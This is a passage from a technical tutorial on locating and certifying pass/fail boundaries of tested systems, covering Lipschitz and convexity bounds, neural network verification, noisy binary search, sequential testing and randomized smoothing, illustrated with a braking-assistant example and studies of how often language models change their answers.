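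The physics of braking supports monotonicity in the assistant's own behaviour, but perception can break it. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) gives counterexamples from models of automatic emergency braking. In one, a car travels at 11 m/s and is more likely to detect an obstacle the closer it is. Its probability of avoiding a collision is 0.2955 if it starts 14 m away and 0.315 if it starts 13 m away, because the better chance of early detection outweighs the lost metre. In another, driving faster helps because the car gets close to the obstacle sooner, which triggers stronger braking. Both counterexamples concern probabilities rather than fixed labels, but a fixed rule that brakes harder at short range could produce the same reversal.

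For language models, difficulty is the natural candidate for an ordering. On *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, all eleven models had lower average scores on advanced problems than on easy ones, by 0.006 to 0.181, although the gap was statistically significant for only one model in the main test. Even average scores can rise with difficulty, however. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved 4.5 per cent of low-difficulty problems in Swahili and 35.7 per cent of medium-difficulty ones. The paper suggests this happened because, on the harder problems, the model switched to a language it handles better.

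Even if a model's average pass rate falls steadily as problems get harder, that doesn't guarantee that a region contains no boundary. A model can solve 95 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones and still fail an easy problem after solving a hard one. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes this as a basic inconsistency of language models. It also found that, during one kind of training, a model's internal representation of human difficulty ratings grew stronger while its representation of automated ratings degraded. So which problems count as harder may depend on who or what ranks them. On this evidence, a tester shouldn't infer from a language model's success on one hard problem that it will pass every easier one.

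### A limit on how fast the score changes

A tester who can see the score may be able to use a limit on how fast it changes. Suppose the score changes by at most K, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance between inputs. If the score at some input is m above the threshold, then every input closer than m/K also passes, because the score can't fall by m over a shorter distance.

For example, suppose the assistant's spare distance is 10 m at 0 km/h and falls by 0.25 m for every km/h, reaching zero at 40 km/h. The tester knows only that the spare distance never changes by more than K = 0.5 m per km/h. The 10 m measured at 0 km/h therefore clears all speeds below 20 km/h. At 20 km/h the tester measures 5 m, which clears speeds up to 30 km/h, and a query at 30 km/h clears speeds up to 35 km/h. Each query at the edge of the cleared range halves the remaining gap to 40 km/h. After seven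 queries, including the one at 0 km/h, the tester has proved that the assistant stops at every speed up to about 39.7 km/h. If K were ten times larger, each query would clear only a twentieth of the remaining gap.

Queries can only give a lower bound on K. Spare distances of 5 m at 20 km/h and 2.5 m at 30 km/h prove that K is at least 0.25 m per km/h, but a steeper dip could lie between any two tested speeds. Assuming a finite K is also stronger than assuming continuity. An assistant whose spare distance jumps when it switches braking routines has no finite K.

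For a trained neural network, a value of K can be calculated from the weights. But Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, observe that such constants are usually too large to give useful distances, or take too much computation to find. One reason they are so large is that K has to cover the steepest slope anywhere, even if the score is nearly flat around a given input.

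A limit on how quickly the slope changes lets the tester use the local slope instead. If the slope at an input has size g and changes by at most M per unit of distance, the score falls by at most gr + Mr²/2 over a distance r. Setting this equal to the margin m gives a clear radius of

r = (√(g² + 2Mm) − g) / M.

At 20 km/h, with m = 5, g = 0.25 and M = 0.01, the radius is 15.3 km/h. The limit on the rate alone gave a radius of 10 km/h, and the actual distance to the boundary is 20 km/h.

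Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, use smoothness to bound the error in an estimate of the distance to the boundary. Their method starts from an input such as an image, moves in the direction in which the score approaches zero fastest, and uses root finding to locate the point where the score is zero. The distance to that point is never less than the true distance to the boundary, so it can't by itself show that a region contains no boundary. They show that the error is bounded for inputs within some distance σ of a sufficiently regular boundary. This gives a lower bound on the true distance, and no change to the image smaller than that bound can alter its label. The regularity condition involves the first and second derivatives of the score. They estimate σ from experiments, so for a real network the certificate is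 only as reliable as that estimate.

Pfrommer and colleagues avoid the problem of curvature by making the core of their classifier a convex function, whose graph never lies below its tangents. Wherever the tangent at an input is above the threshold, the score is too. In the simplest version, the clear radius is therefore the score divided by its slope at that input, with no limit on the slope elsewhere. If a fixed transformation processes the input first, the radius must also be divided by the transformation's Lipschitz constant. The guarantee covers only one of the two labels, which suits problems such as malware detection, where an attacker wants to disguise malware as harmless software and has no reason to do the reverse.

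By contrast, the assistant's spare distance is concave in a simple physical model, because stopping distance grows faster and faster with speed. Its tangents can therefore rule out a boundary only in regions where every speed fails. But between any two speeds, a concave score never falls below the straight line joining its values at those speeds. If both speeds pass, so does every speed between them, and the tester needs only the two labels. Passes at 0 and 40 would show that the whole range passes. As with monotonicity, this conclusion depends on the physical model covering everything the assistant does, including its perception.

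### Bounds computed from the model's internals

With access to a network's weights, a program can calculate limits on the score for a whole region of inputs at once. For example, suppose a small network computes the score for speed v as 25 − h₁ + h₂/2, where the neurons are h₁ = max(0, v − 10) and h₂ = max(0, v − 20). For speeds from 0 to 40, h₁ lies between 0 and 30 and h₂ between 0 and 20. The score is therefore at least 25 − 30 + 0 = −5, which isn't enough to prove that every speed passes.

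The true minimum is 5, at 40 km/h. The calculated bound is too low because it combines the largest h₁, which occurs only at 40, with the smallest h₂, which occurs only up to 20. Applying the same calculation to smaller ranges gives tighter bounds, with a score of at least 15 from 0 to 20, at least 5 from 20 to 30, and at least 0 from 30 to 40. Since a score of 0 is a pass, these bounds prove without any queries that the network passes at every speed from 0 to 40.

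A program can also split the region into cases by whether each neuron's output is zero or positive. Within each case the score is a straight-line function, so its exact minimum is easy to find. But n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and Kochenderfer that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from such neurons, meaning that no known method is always fast. Programs therefore combine rough bounds with selective splitting. Pfrommer and colleagues report that one such program, α,β-CROWN, won the 2021 and 2022 competitions for neural network verification, but they found that methods of this kind scale poorly to large networks.

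The successes Brau and colleagues describe include classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour images). Language models in use in 2026 are thousands of times larger, and many vendors don't publish their weights. Better software can make more networks practical to verify, but the hardness result applies to the problem itself, so the worst cases will remain hard. Randomized smoothing doesn't need access to a model's internals, but it certifies a new classifier that averages the original one over random noise.

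Another obstacle, besides size, is that these programs usually prove only that a label stays the same for all small changes to the network's inputs, which are pixels in the assistant's camera network. A proof about every image within a small pixel distance of one photograph doesn't cover every image the camera might take between 0 and 40 km/h. To prove that the car stops, the engineer would also need a model of how speed, fog and lighting change the image, and of how the control software and brakes respond to the network's output.

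### What 300 passes without a failure prove

Random sampling requires no assumption about the shape of the boundary, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the tester draws speeds at random, in the proportions in which drivers will use them, and the assistant fails on a fraction q of these draws. The probability of n passes in a row is then (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.01 and n = 300, this is about 0.049, so an assistant with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass all 300 runs less than 5 per cent of the time. After 300 passes in a row, the tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

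If all n runs pass, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A bound of one in a thousand therefore requires about 3,000 passes, and one in a million requires about three million. The bound does not depend on the number of variables, so sampling remains possible for inputs with thousands of dimensions, where grids and monotone boxes are infeasible.

The bound doesn't show where the failures are. If drivers use all speeds from 0 to 64 km/h equally often, the failure rate could be below 1 per cent even if the assistant failed at every speed in a stretch nearly 0.64 km/h wide around 30 km/h. A driver who always set it to 30 km/h would then have a collision every time.

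The tester also has to draw the runs independently and from the right distribution. Three hundred passes in summer are weak evidence of how the assistant handles winter fog. The tester must also decide in advance to do 300 runs on one version of the assistant. If engineers make a small repair after every failure and restart the count, they will eventually get 300 passes in a row by luck, even if the repairs are useless.

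Unlike the other methods in this section, the sampling bound doesn't require each speed to have a fixed label. If the assistant sometimes stops at 41 km/h and sometimes doesn't, q includes those chance failures, provided each run independently samples both the speed and the assistant's behavior at that speed.

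## Systems that pass and fail on the same input

When an input can pass on one run and fail on the next, as with the driving assistant on a wet road, a single label doesn't show which side of the boundary the input is on. The boundary then needs a new definition.

### A boundary between pass rates

The inputs whose pass rate p(x) is at least the target rate τ form a fixed set, even though the labels vary. The new boundary is the boundary of this set. The pass rate replaces the score, and τ is its threshold.

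Suppose the assistant always stops the car in time on a wet road at speeds up to 40 km/h. Above that, its pass rate falls by 0.1 for every km/h and reaches zero at 50 km/h. The boundary is then 45 km/h if τ is 0.5 and 41 km/h if τ is 0.9. At 45 km/h the car hits the obstacle half the time, so a tester concerned with safety would want τ much closer to 1.

One can also think of each run as having its own speed limit, which depends on the grip of the tyres and on when the camera detects the obstacle. The pass rate at speed x is then the probability that the limit is at least x, so it never increases with speed. The boundary for τ = ½ is the median limit. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) uses this correspondence to find the median of an unknown quantity from yes/no answers alone.

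### What one label is worth

If the assistant has a pass rate of 0.9 at two speeds, one run at each gives opposite labels with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent. The tester then appears to have a bracket, although both speeds are on the same side of any target pass rate below 0.9. Two runs at a single speed disagree just as often. From one run, the tester can be certain only that the pass rate at that speed is above zero if the run passed, or below one if it failed.

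Bisection compounds the problem because it never rechecks a half it has discarded. Suppose the road is dry and the assistant always stops at speeds up to 40.3 km/h and never above, but a faulty contact sensor reports the wrong result in one run out of ten. Six bisection steps include at least one wrong label with probability 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. The first wrong label makes the search discard the half that contains the limit, so the final bracket cannot contain it.

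For example, the sensor might wrongly report a collision at 32 km/h. The search then tests 16, 24, 28, 30 and 31 km/h, gets five correct passes, and ends with a bracket from 31 to 32. The only warning sign is that every label after the mistake is a pass. A tester who sees this should repeat the run at 32 km/h, because the upper end of the bracket depends entirely on that run.

### Repeating each test

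One fix is to run each speed nine times and take the majority label. If each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability 0.09 per cent. Over six steps, the chance of at least one wrong majority is about 0.5 per cent, and the test takes 54 queries. The tester can stop at each speed as soon as five labels agree, which gives the same verdicts and takes about 33 queries on average.

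This works for the faulty sensor because its error rate is the same everywhere. On the wet road, the labels become less informative as the search gets closer to 45 km/h.

| Speed (km/h) | Pass rate | Gap to τ = ½ | Majority of nine is wrong | Runs for a fairly reliable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.09% | 7 |
| 43 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 9.9% | 25 |
| 44 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 26.7% | 100 |
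| 44.9 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 47.5% | 10,000 |

The last column is calculated as follows. In n independent runs, the observed share of passes has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 1/(2√n). To tell which side of τ the pass rate p is on, the tester needs the gap g between p and τ to be about two standard deviations, or 1/√n. This gives n ≈ 1/g², so halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed.

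Without noise, bisection needs only one more query to halve the interval containing the boundary. With noise, if the pass rate changes smoothly with speed, halving the error in speed also halves the difference in pass rate that must be detected, which takes four times as many runs. The number of extra runs required because of noise therefore grows with the desired precision.

Karp and Kleinberg prove a version of this in *Noisy binary search and its applications*. When τ is one half, the majority of 2 ln(1/δ)/g² runs, rounded up, is wrong with probability less than δ. For a gap g of 0.1 and an error probability δ of 1 per cent, the formula gives 922 runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, lowers this to 231.

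The tester doesn't know the gap in advance, however. Karp and Kleinberg's procedure therefore works in phases, each using more runs to detect a smaller gap, and stops when one outcome is clearly ahead. The average number of runs is only slightly higher than if the tester had known the gap. But if the pass rate is exactly one half, their error bound implies that the procedure has more than a 75 per cent chance of never stopping. The same difficulty arises when a score that a computer can only approximate is exactly zero.

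### Searching with unreliable labels

Repeating each step until its label is reliable wastes information, because later queries also provide evidence about earlier ones. Algorithms in the literature on noisy binary search use this evidence.

In the simplest model, every label is wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others, as with the faulty sensor. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2025) traces the study of this model to a 1974 paper in Russian by Burnashev and Zigangirov, which computer scientists overlooked for decades. The search starts by giving every possible position of the limit an equal weight. It queries near the point that splits the total weight in half, then raises the weights of the positions that agree with the label and lowers the others.

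If the first run, at 32 km/h, is a pass, the positions above 32 get 90 per cent of the weight and those below get 10 per cent. The next query is at about 46 km/h, slightly below the 48 that ordinary bisection would use. If the pass was a mistake, later labels gradually move the weight back below 32, so the search can recover from the error, which ordinary bisection can't do.

The cost has a simple interpretation. Finding one of n equally likely positions takes log₂ n bits of information. A label with error rate e supplies I(e) = 1 − H(e) bits, where

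H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

measures the uncertainty that remains. At e = 0.1, each label supplies 0.53 bits. Dereniowski and his co-authors prove that on average

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + 3) / I(e)

queries are enough to find the position with error probability at most δ. Burnashev and Zigangirov's bound has log₂((1 − e)/e) in place of the 3. This makes little difference at e = 0.1, but it grows without limit as the errors disappear and the problem becomes easier.

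For 64 stretches of 1 km/h each and an error of 0.5 per cent, the newer formula gives about 31 queries, only slightly fewer than the 33 for majorities that stop early. For a million positions, it gives about 58, compared with about 133 for majorities of eleven that stop early. A tester with a short range of speeds can therefore reasonably use the simpler majority method.

Dereniowski and colleagues also found a mistake in an influential earlier proof by Ben-Or and Hassidim. The proof sorts all the queries by position and treats the answers in a given stretch as independent, but the search chooses each position based on earlier answers. In the braking test, the fastest speed that such a search queries would always be labelled a fail, because a pass there would have pushed the next query higher. A tester who estimates pass rates from a search's labels therefore gets biased figures and needs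 fresh runs instead.

### When the error rate depends on the input

Karp and Kleinberg's model suits the wet road better. They assume n inputs in a known order, such as speeds from fast to slow, where the pass rate never falls from one input to the next. The pass rates are unknown and can be arbitrarily close to τ.

The search must return two neighbouring inputs such that some value between their pass rates, inclusive, is within a tolerance η of τ. The papers call this tolerance ε, but η is less likely to be confused with a distance between inputs. Karp and Kleinberg give algorithms that succeed with probability at least ¾ after on the order of (1/η²) log n queries, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Plain bisection with repeated queries needs an extra factor of log log n, because each step must be reliable enough for all the steps to be correct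 together.

In practice this theoretical advantage is worthless. Gretta and Price (2024), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, estimate that the better of the two algorithms overtakes simple repetition only when n exceeds a number with trillions of digits. Their own algorithm needs

(1/C) × (log₂ n + smaller terms)

queries, where C is the most information that one label can supply when the pass rates are τ − η and τ + η. They prove that no method can improve on the leading term. It first runs the weighting search as if all pass rates were τ − η or τ + η. This may not single out one position, but it spends a known share of its time at acceptable ones. The algorithm then picks a few positions from the list of those visited and runs a slower, safer search on them. In experiments with η = 0.1, it beat repetition from about a thousand positions upwards and used 2.3 times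 fewer queries at a billion.

For τ = ½ and η = 0.1, each halving of the range takes about 34 queries. A safety target such as τ = 0.99 requires a tolerance below 0.005, and at 0.004 each halving takes roughly 860 queries.

These methods are also useful outside braking tests. Gretta and Price mention finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population, and finding which change to a program introduced a bug when the test for the bug is unreliable.

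### What counts as an acceptable answer

The definition of an acceptable answer allows the pass rate to jump. Suppose the rate is 0.95 at 40 km/h and 0.05 at 41 km/h. Neither rate is close to one half, but one half lies between them, so the pair of speeds is acceptable for every tolerance. As with ordinary brackets, this does not require assuming continuity.

When the pass rate is flat, a search can correctly return speeds far from the boundary. Suppose the pass rate were 0.55 at every speed from 20 to 45 km/h and 0.1 above that. The boundary for τ = ½ would be at 45 km/h, but with η = 0.1 a search could correctly return the pair 21 and 22 km/h, more than 20 km/h below the boundary. The guarantee concerns the pass rate, so the tester can use it to limit the distance only if they know how steeply the pass rate falls. On the original wet road it falls by 0.1 per km/h, so the same tolerance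 puts the answer within about 1 km/h of the boundary.

### Confidence brackets

All of these searches assume that the pass rate changes in only one direction. This assumption is false if the assistant passes less often between 20 and 24 km/h than at speeds just below and above that range. A presence guarantee does not require it.

The tester needs two inputs and enough runs at each to show that one pass rate is above τ and the other is below it. If each of these two conclusions has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, both are correct with at least 95 per cent confidence. The enclosure theorem then applies to the set of inputs with p(x) ≥ τ, and any path between the two inputs contains a boundary point of that set. This holds even if the pass rate jumps, or rises and falls several times, along the path. The two inputs and the path between them form a confidence bracket.

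For τ = ½, six runs at each end can be enough. If the pass rate at 40 km/h were one half or less, six passes in six runs would have a probability of at most 1/64. The same bound applies to six fails in six runs at 50 km/h if the pass rate there were one half or more. Together, these two results place a boundary point between 40 and 50 km/h with about 97 per cent confidence. As with random sampling, the tester must choose the number of runs beforehand.

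With a higher target τ, the passing end needs more runs than the failing end. For τ = 0.9 and 97.5 per cent confidence, two fails in two runs are enough at the failing end, but the passing end needs 36 passes in a row. For τ = 0.99, the passing end needs 368.

Bisection can narrow a confidence bracket if the tester divides the permitted risk among the steps. With six steps and a total risk of 3 per cent, each verdict can have at most a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong. At some midpoints, no practical number of runs will produce a verdict, and the tester can try a nearby speed or report the current bracket.

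*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds this third possibility into a tool that checks whether an AI agent has become worse after an update. The tool returns pass, fail or inconclusive, based on confidence intervals for the pass rate. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of 0.10 takes about 100 runs per scenario. At 5 to 15 dollars a run, checking 50 scenarios once would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars. The standard formula gives about 100 runs for a drop from a known pass rate of 0.9 to 0.8, but about 210 for a drop from 0.5 to 0.4, so the estimate is too low for agents near the boundary.

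Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough saves many runs. AgentAssay uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which reduced the number of runs by 78 per cent in Bhardwaj's experiments. For τ = ½ and a tolerance of 0.1, a simple version of this test runs the assistant until passes outnumber fails by ten or fails outnumber passes by ten. At a pass rate of 0.6, the test takes 48 runs on average and gives the wrong verdict 1.7 per cent of the time. At 0.9, it takes about 12 runs on average. At exactly one half, it takes 100 runs on average, and the two verdicts are equally likely.

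However, this rule's verdicts are weaker. A "pass" shows with high confidence only that the pass rate is above 0.4, and a "fail" only that it is below 0.6. Two opposite verdicts therefore don't always enclose a boundary point for τ = ½. When they don't enclose one, at least one of the two pass rates is within 0.1 of one half, so the pair still satisfies Karp and Kleinberg's definition.

### Whether EDGE's distance can absorb noise

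Goutham and colleagues claim that EDGE can handle varying labels if its ε, again a distance, is large enough to absorb the variation.

To see when this holds, suppose every input with an unreliable label (one whose pass rate is neither 0 nor 1) lies within a distance w of the boundary. Each EDGE bracket is a pass and a fail at most ε apart. If both labels are reliable, a boundary point lies between them. If one is unreliable, that input is within w of the boundary and the other is within w + ε. So the claim is roughly right when w is less than ε, although some points may still be almost 2ε from the boundary, twice the claimed distance.

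On the wet road, w is 5 km/h. With ε at 1 km/h, bisection from 0 to 64 tests 32 and then 48 km/h. The pass rate at 48 is 0.2, so in one search out of five the car stops there by luck, and the final bracket is at least 3 km/h above the boundary. To allow for the noise, ε would have to be more than 5 km/h. No ε is useful for the faulty sensor, because it makes mistakes at every speed.

Noise also harms a walk along the boundary more than a bisection search. Bisection needs only a few queries, while a walk can make hundreds, nearly all of them close to the boundary, where labels tend to be least reliable. In the earlier fog example, the walk took about 220 queries. At a 10 per cent error rate, the chance that all 220 labels are correct is less than one in ten billion. Repeating each query nine times and taking the majority label still leaves an 18 per cent chance of at least one error, and raises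 the total to 1,980 queries. The proof that the walk returns to its start also fails, because it requires a grid point to have the same label each time it is queried.

Goutham and colleagues leave noisy systems to future work, and none of their tests included an input whose label varied between runs. To map the unreliable band, a tester could use repeated runs to trace two boundaries, one for τ = 0.9 and one for τ = 0.1. On the wet road, these would be at 41 and 49 km/h.

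### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, present Dynamic Boundary Evaluation (DBE), a method for finding prompts that a given language model passes about half the time. Prompts that a model always or never passes give little information about its capability, and they are why fixed benchmarks stop distinguishing between strong models.

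DBE covers four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following constraints such as a length limit, and sticking to a correct answer when the user disputes it. Each test item combines a basic request with up to three "skills" that make it harder, such as a role-play setting. For each kind of behaviour, nine reference models with 4 to 72 billion parameters attempted each of 500 items 40 times. Wang and colleagues kept an item if at least one model passed it between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, which left between 183 and 416 items for each kind of behaviour.

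They then fitted the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives every model an ability θ and every item a difficulty β, and sets

probability of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

The pass rate is one half when ability equals difficulty and 0.73 when ability is one unit higher. The formula assumes that the same items are hard for all models, which is a strong form of monotonicity.

A search program looks for new items near a particular model's boundary. It favours requests and skills that have already produced pass rates near one half. For 29 of the 36 combinations of model and category, the items it found had an average predicted pass rate between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst average was 0.83, for a small DeepSeek model on harmful requests. The program found harder items for stronger models, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97.

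Pass rates for single items are much less certain than these averages. With 40 trials and a pass rate of one half, the standard error is √(0.25/40) = 0.079. If a model passes an item 20 times out of 40, the true pass rate could be between about 0.34 and 0.66, at 95 per cent confidence. The model would have to pass at least 27 times to show that the rate is above one half. Sampling error also affects which items fall inside the retention band. An item with a true pass rate of 0.15 has a 24 per cent chance of at least 8 passes out of 40, which would put it inside the band.

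The Rasch model also introduces error. Its predictions differed from the observed pass rates by a root mean square of 0.14 to 0.34, well above the 0.079 expected from chance alone.

Wang and colleagues also placed five new models on the scale. In 7 of 20 cases, the new model's ability was outside the range of the reference models. The most extreme case was Falcon-H1R-7B on harmful requests, with an ability of 3.60, compared with 1.05 for the highest reference model. After they added 47 harder items, the estimate dropped to 3.28, with a stated standard error of 0.03. The drop is about ten times the standard error, which doesn't account for uncertainty in the items' difficulties or in the Rasch model itself.

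If the trials are independent, the counts of passes support confidence statements about single items, but the difficulties, abilities and predicted pass rates are only estimates. DBE also goes back to defining a boundary by scores. If adding one skill to a prompt lowers a model's pass rate from 0.9 to 0.1, a boundary lies between the two prompts, but DBE's search would reward neither prompt much because neither has a pass rate near one half.

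Its data could still provide confidence brackets. Suppose a model passes a request 35 times out of 40, but only 5 times out of 40 when one skill is added. If the true pass rate were one half, each count would have a probability of less than one in a million. The two prompts then bracket the boundary to within one added skill, without using the Rasch model.

### How often language models change their answers

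For language models, the amount of variation depends on the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model is supposed to choose the most likely token every time.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds (starting numbers for the random choices) at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests got more than one label. When partial help was merged into one of the other two labels, the average was 11 or 18 per cent, depending on which label it was merged into.

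Even at temperature 0, between 5 and 12 per cent of requests got different labels across the five seeds. One reason is that the software doesn't always repeat its calculations exactly. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73 per cent of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 18 per cent. The labelling model also added variation, giving mixed labels for 9 of the 154 requests to which Qwen had given five identical answers.

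The share of requests whose label changes between runs depends on the number of runs, so it doesn't measure how many requests are near a boundary with τ = ½. For example, a request that a model refuses 99 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one other label in 20 runs. Larsen provides a more relevant figure, finding that a single answer from Llama agreed with the majority of the 20 runs in 92.5 per cent of cases. This slightly overstates the reliability of one run, because that run is one of the 20.

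Larsen recommends at least three runs per request. That may be enough for an average over many requests, but not for a bracket, because a model with a pass rate of one half produces three passes in a row one time in eight.

The variation is smaller on tasks with a clear answer. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports running four models twice on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with identical settings and no deliberate randomness. Between 1.2 and 2.3 per cent of the outcomes changed. About as many improved as got worse, so overall accuracy did not shift systematically.

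This cancelling explains why total scores can look stable when individual labels aren't. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), each model's accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points between runs, and their ranking stayed the same. That is reassuring for someone comparing models, but a boundary search depends on the label of one input at a time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) shows Claude Sonnet 4 switching between two answers on almost every run of a question about being disconnected. The question was chosen because its answers varied so much, so it isn't typical, but a boundary search is designed to find such inputs.

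### Runs that are not independent

All the calculations above assume independent runs. In the extreme case, a system stores its first answer and returns it whenever it gets the same input again. A fixed random seed can have this effect on a language model. Nine runs then give no more information than one, so a majority of nine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and bisection again has a 47 per cent chance of failure. *Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026) uses the same fact in a proof about noisy binary search, where rereading an entry adds no information.

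Partial dependence is more common and harder to notice. If any two runs have a correlation of r, then n runs are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, the 40 trials of a DBE item would be worth about 8, and the standard error would be 0.175 instead of 0.079. No number of further runs could make them worth more than 10. In a braking test, such a correlation could come from the weather, since all the runs of one morning share the same wet road. Spreading the runs over several days helps more than adding runs on the same day.

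The system can also change during the test. *Ask Again* (2026) collected repeated answers to each question from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, mostly within a few minutes. Answers further apart in time were no less similar, so there was no sign of gradual drift on that timescale. But the recorded model name varied within 101 of 1,200 batches, and Perplexity's records contained no model name.

Such a change can create a bracket where there is no boundary. Suppose one version of the assistant always stops at speeds up to 50 km/h, and an update lowers this limit to 30 km/h. A tester who runs the old version at 40 km/h and the new one at 44 km/h sees only passes at 40 and only fails at 44. Neither version has a boundary between those speeds, but more runs at 40 before the update and at 44 after it would not reveal this. Alternating between the two speeds would, because the passes at 40 km/h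 would stop when the update arrived.

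## Averaging over random noise to certify a distance from the boundary

Labels alone can't show that a region is free of failures, because there could always be failures between the tested inputs. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by building a new classifier that gives each input x the majority label over many noisy copies of x. The new classifier can't change its label quickly, whatever the original one does, so a tester can prove that it has no boundary within a certain distance of x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard form of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) and used it to protect image classifiers against attackers who alter an image slightly.

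### The certified radius

Suppose the assistant passes at every speed below 40 km/h and fails at 40 and above. To find the smoothed label at 35 km/h, the tester draws each speed at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 35 and standard deviation σ = 2 km/h. Only 0.62 per cent of the runs are at 40 or above, so the assistant passes the other 99.38 per cent and the smoothed label is pass.

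Let p be a lower confidence bound on the share of noisy runs that have the majority label. With two labels, the smoothed classifier has the same label at every input closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 when p is one half and grows without limit as p approaches 1. If the tester knew the share exactly, p would be 0.9938. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9938) = 2.5, the radius would be 5 km/h, the distance from 35 to the limit.

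The original classifier only has to be measurable, so that its probability of passing under noise is well defined. Any program someone could write meets this condition, and so does the assistant that passes at rational speeds and fails at all others. Every speed is a boundary point of that assistant. But a speed drawn from a Gaussian distribution is irrational with probability 1, so the smoothed version fails everywhere and has no boundary.

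The original classifier can also be random, as long as each run is independent of earlier ones. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes a classifier that breaks this rule by returning 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on. A tester who makes 100,000 calls would certify the label 0, but calls after the first million would contradict it.

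### The worst-case argument

The proof idea is easiest to see with uniform noise, the warm-up example in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019). Suppose the tester draws speeds evenly from 27 to 43 km/h, a 16 km/h range centred on 35, and the assistant passes on 13 km/h of it. Moving the centre by r km/h adds r km/h at one end and drops r km/h at the other. At worst, every speed dropped was a pass and every speed added is a fail, which leaves 13 − r km/h of passes. Passes remain the majority as long as 13 − r is more than 8, so the smoothed label can't change if the centre moves by less than 5 km/h.

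If the centre of the Gaussian noise moves from 35 to 38 km/h, speeds around 41 become 29 times as likely, and speeds around 32 become 29 times less likely. Suppose the tester knows only that 0.62 per cent of the runs around 35 failed. The share of failures around 38 is then largest if all the failures are at the highest speeds, because the probability of those speeds increases by the largest factor. The worst case is therefore an assistant that passes below a certain speed and fails above it. For a failure share of 0.62 per cent, that speed is 40 km/h.

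In general, after a move of length r, the worst-case classifier still has a majority share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This is above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. With several variables, the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, as follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best statistical test between two hypotheses.

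The assistant in the example is the worst case, so the radius equals the true distance. For other classifiers, the smoothed boundary may be farther away, but Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

With smoothing, the tester no longer has to assume a limit on how fast a score changes. The noise ensures that σΦ⁻¹(pass share), a score for the smoothed classifier, changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, even if the original classifier jumps.

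The same argument works for a target rate τ other than one half. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the radius in that case as σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). At 35 km/h with τ = 0.9, the radius is 2.4 km/h, because the share of passes falls to 90 per cent at about 37.4 km/h.

### How many runs a certificate takes

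The tester has to estimate the majority share. Cohen and colleagues use 100 runs to guess the majority label and then 100,000 fresh runs to calculate p, usually with 99.9 per cent confidence. They use fresh runs so that luck in the first 100 doesn't count as evidence for the chosen label. If p is not above one half, the tester gets no certificate.

At 35 km/h, a typical batch of 1,000 runs has 994 passes. This gives p = 0.982 and a radius of 4.2 km/h. With 100,000 runs, the radius is typically 4.9 km/h.

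Even if all n runs agree, p is only 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9 per cent confidence, which limits the radius.

| Radius | In the example (σ = 2 km/h) | Runs needed if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 2 km/h | 40 |
| 2σ | 4 km/h | 301 |
| 3σ | 6 km/h | 5,114 |
| 4σ | 8 km/h | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | 10 km/h | about 24 million |

With 100,000 noisy samples, the certified radius is at most 3.81σ, even for a classifier that passes every input. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but their formula gives more than twice as many.

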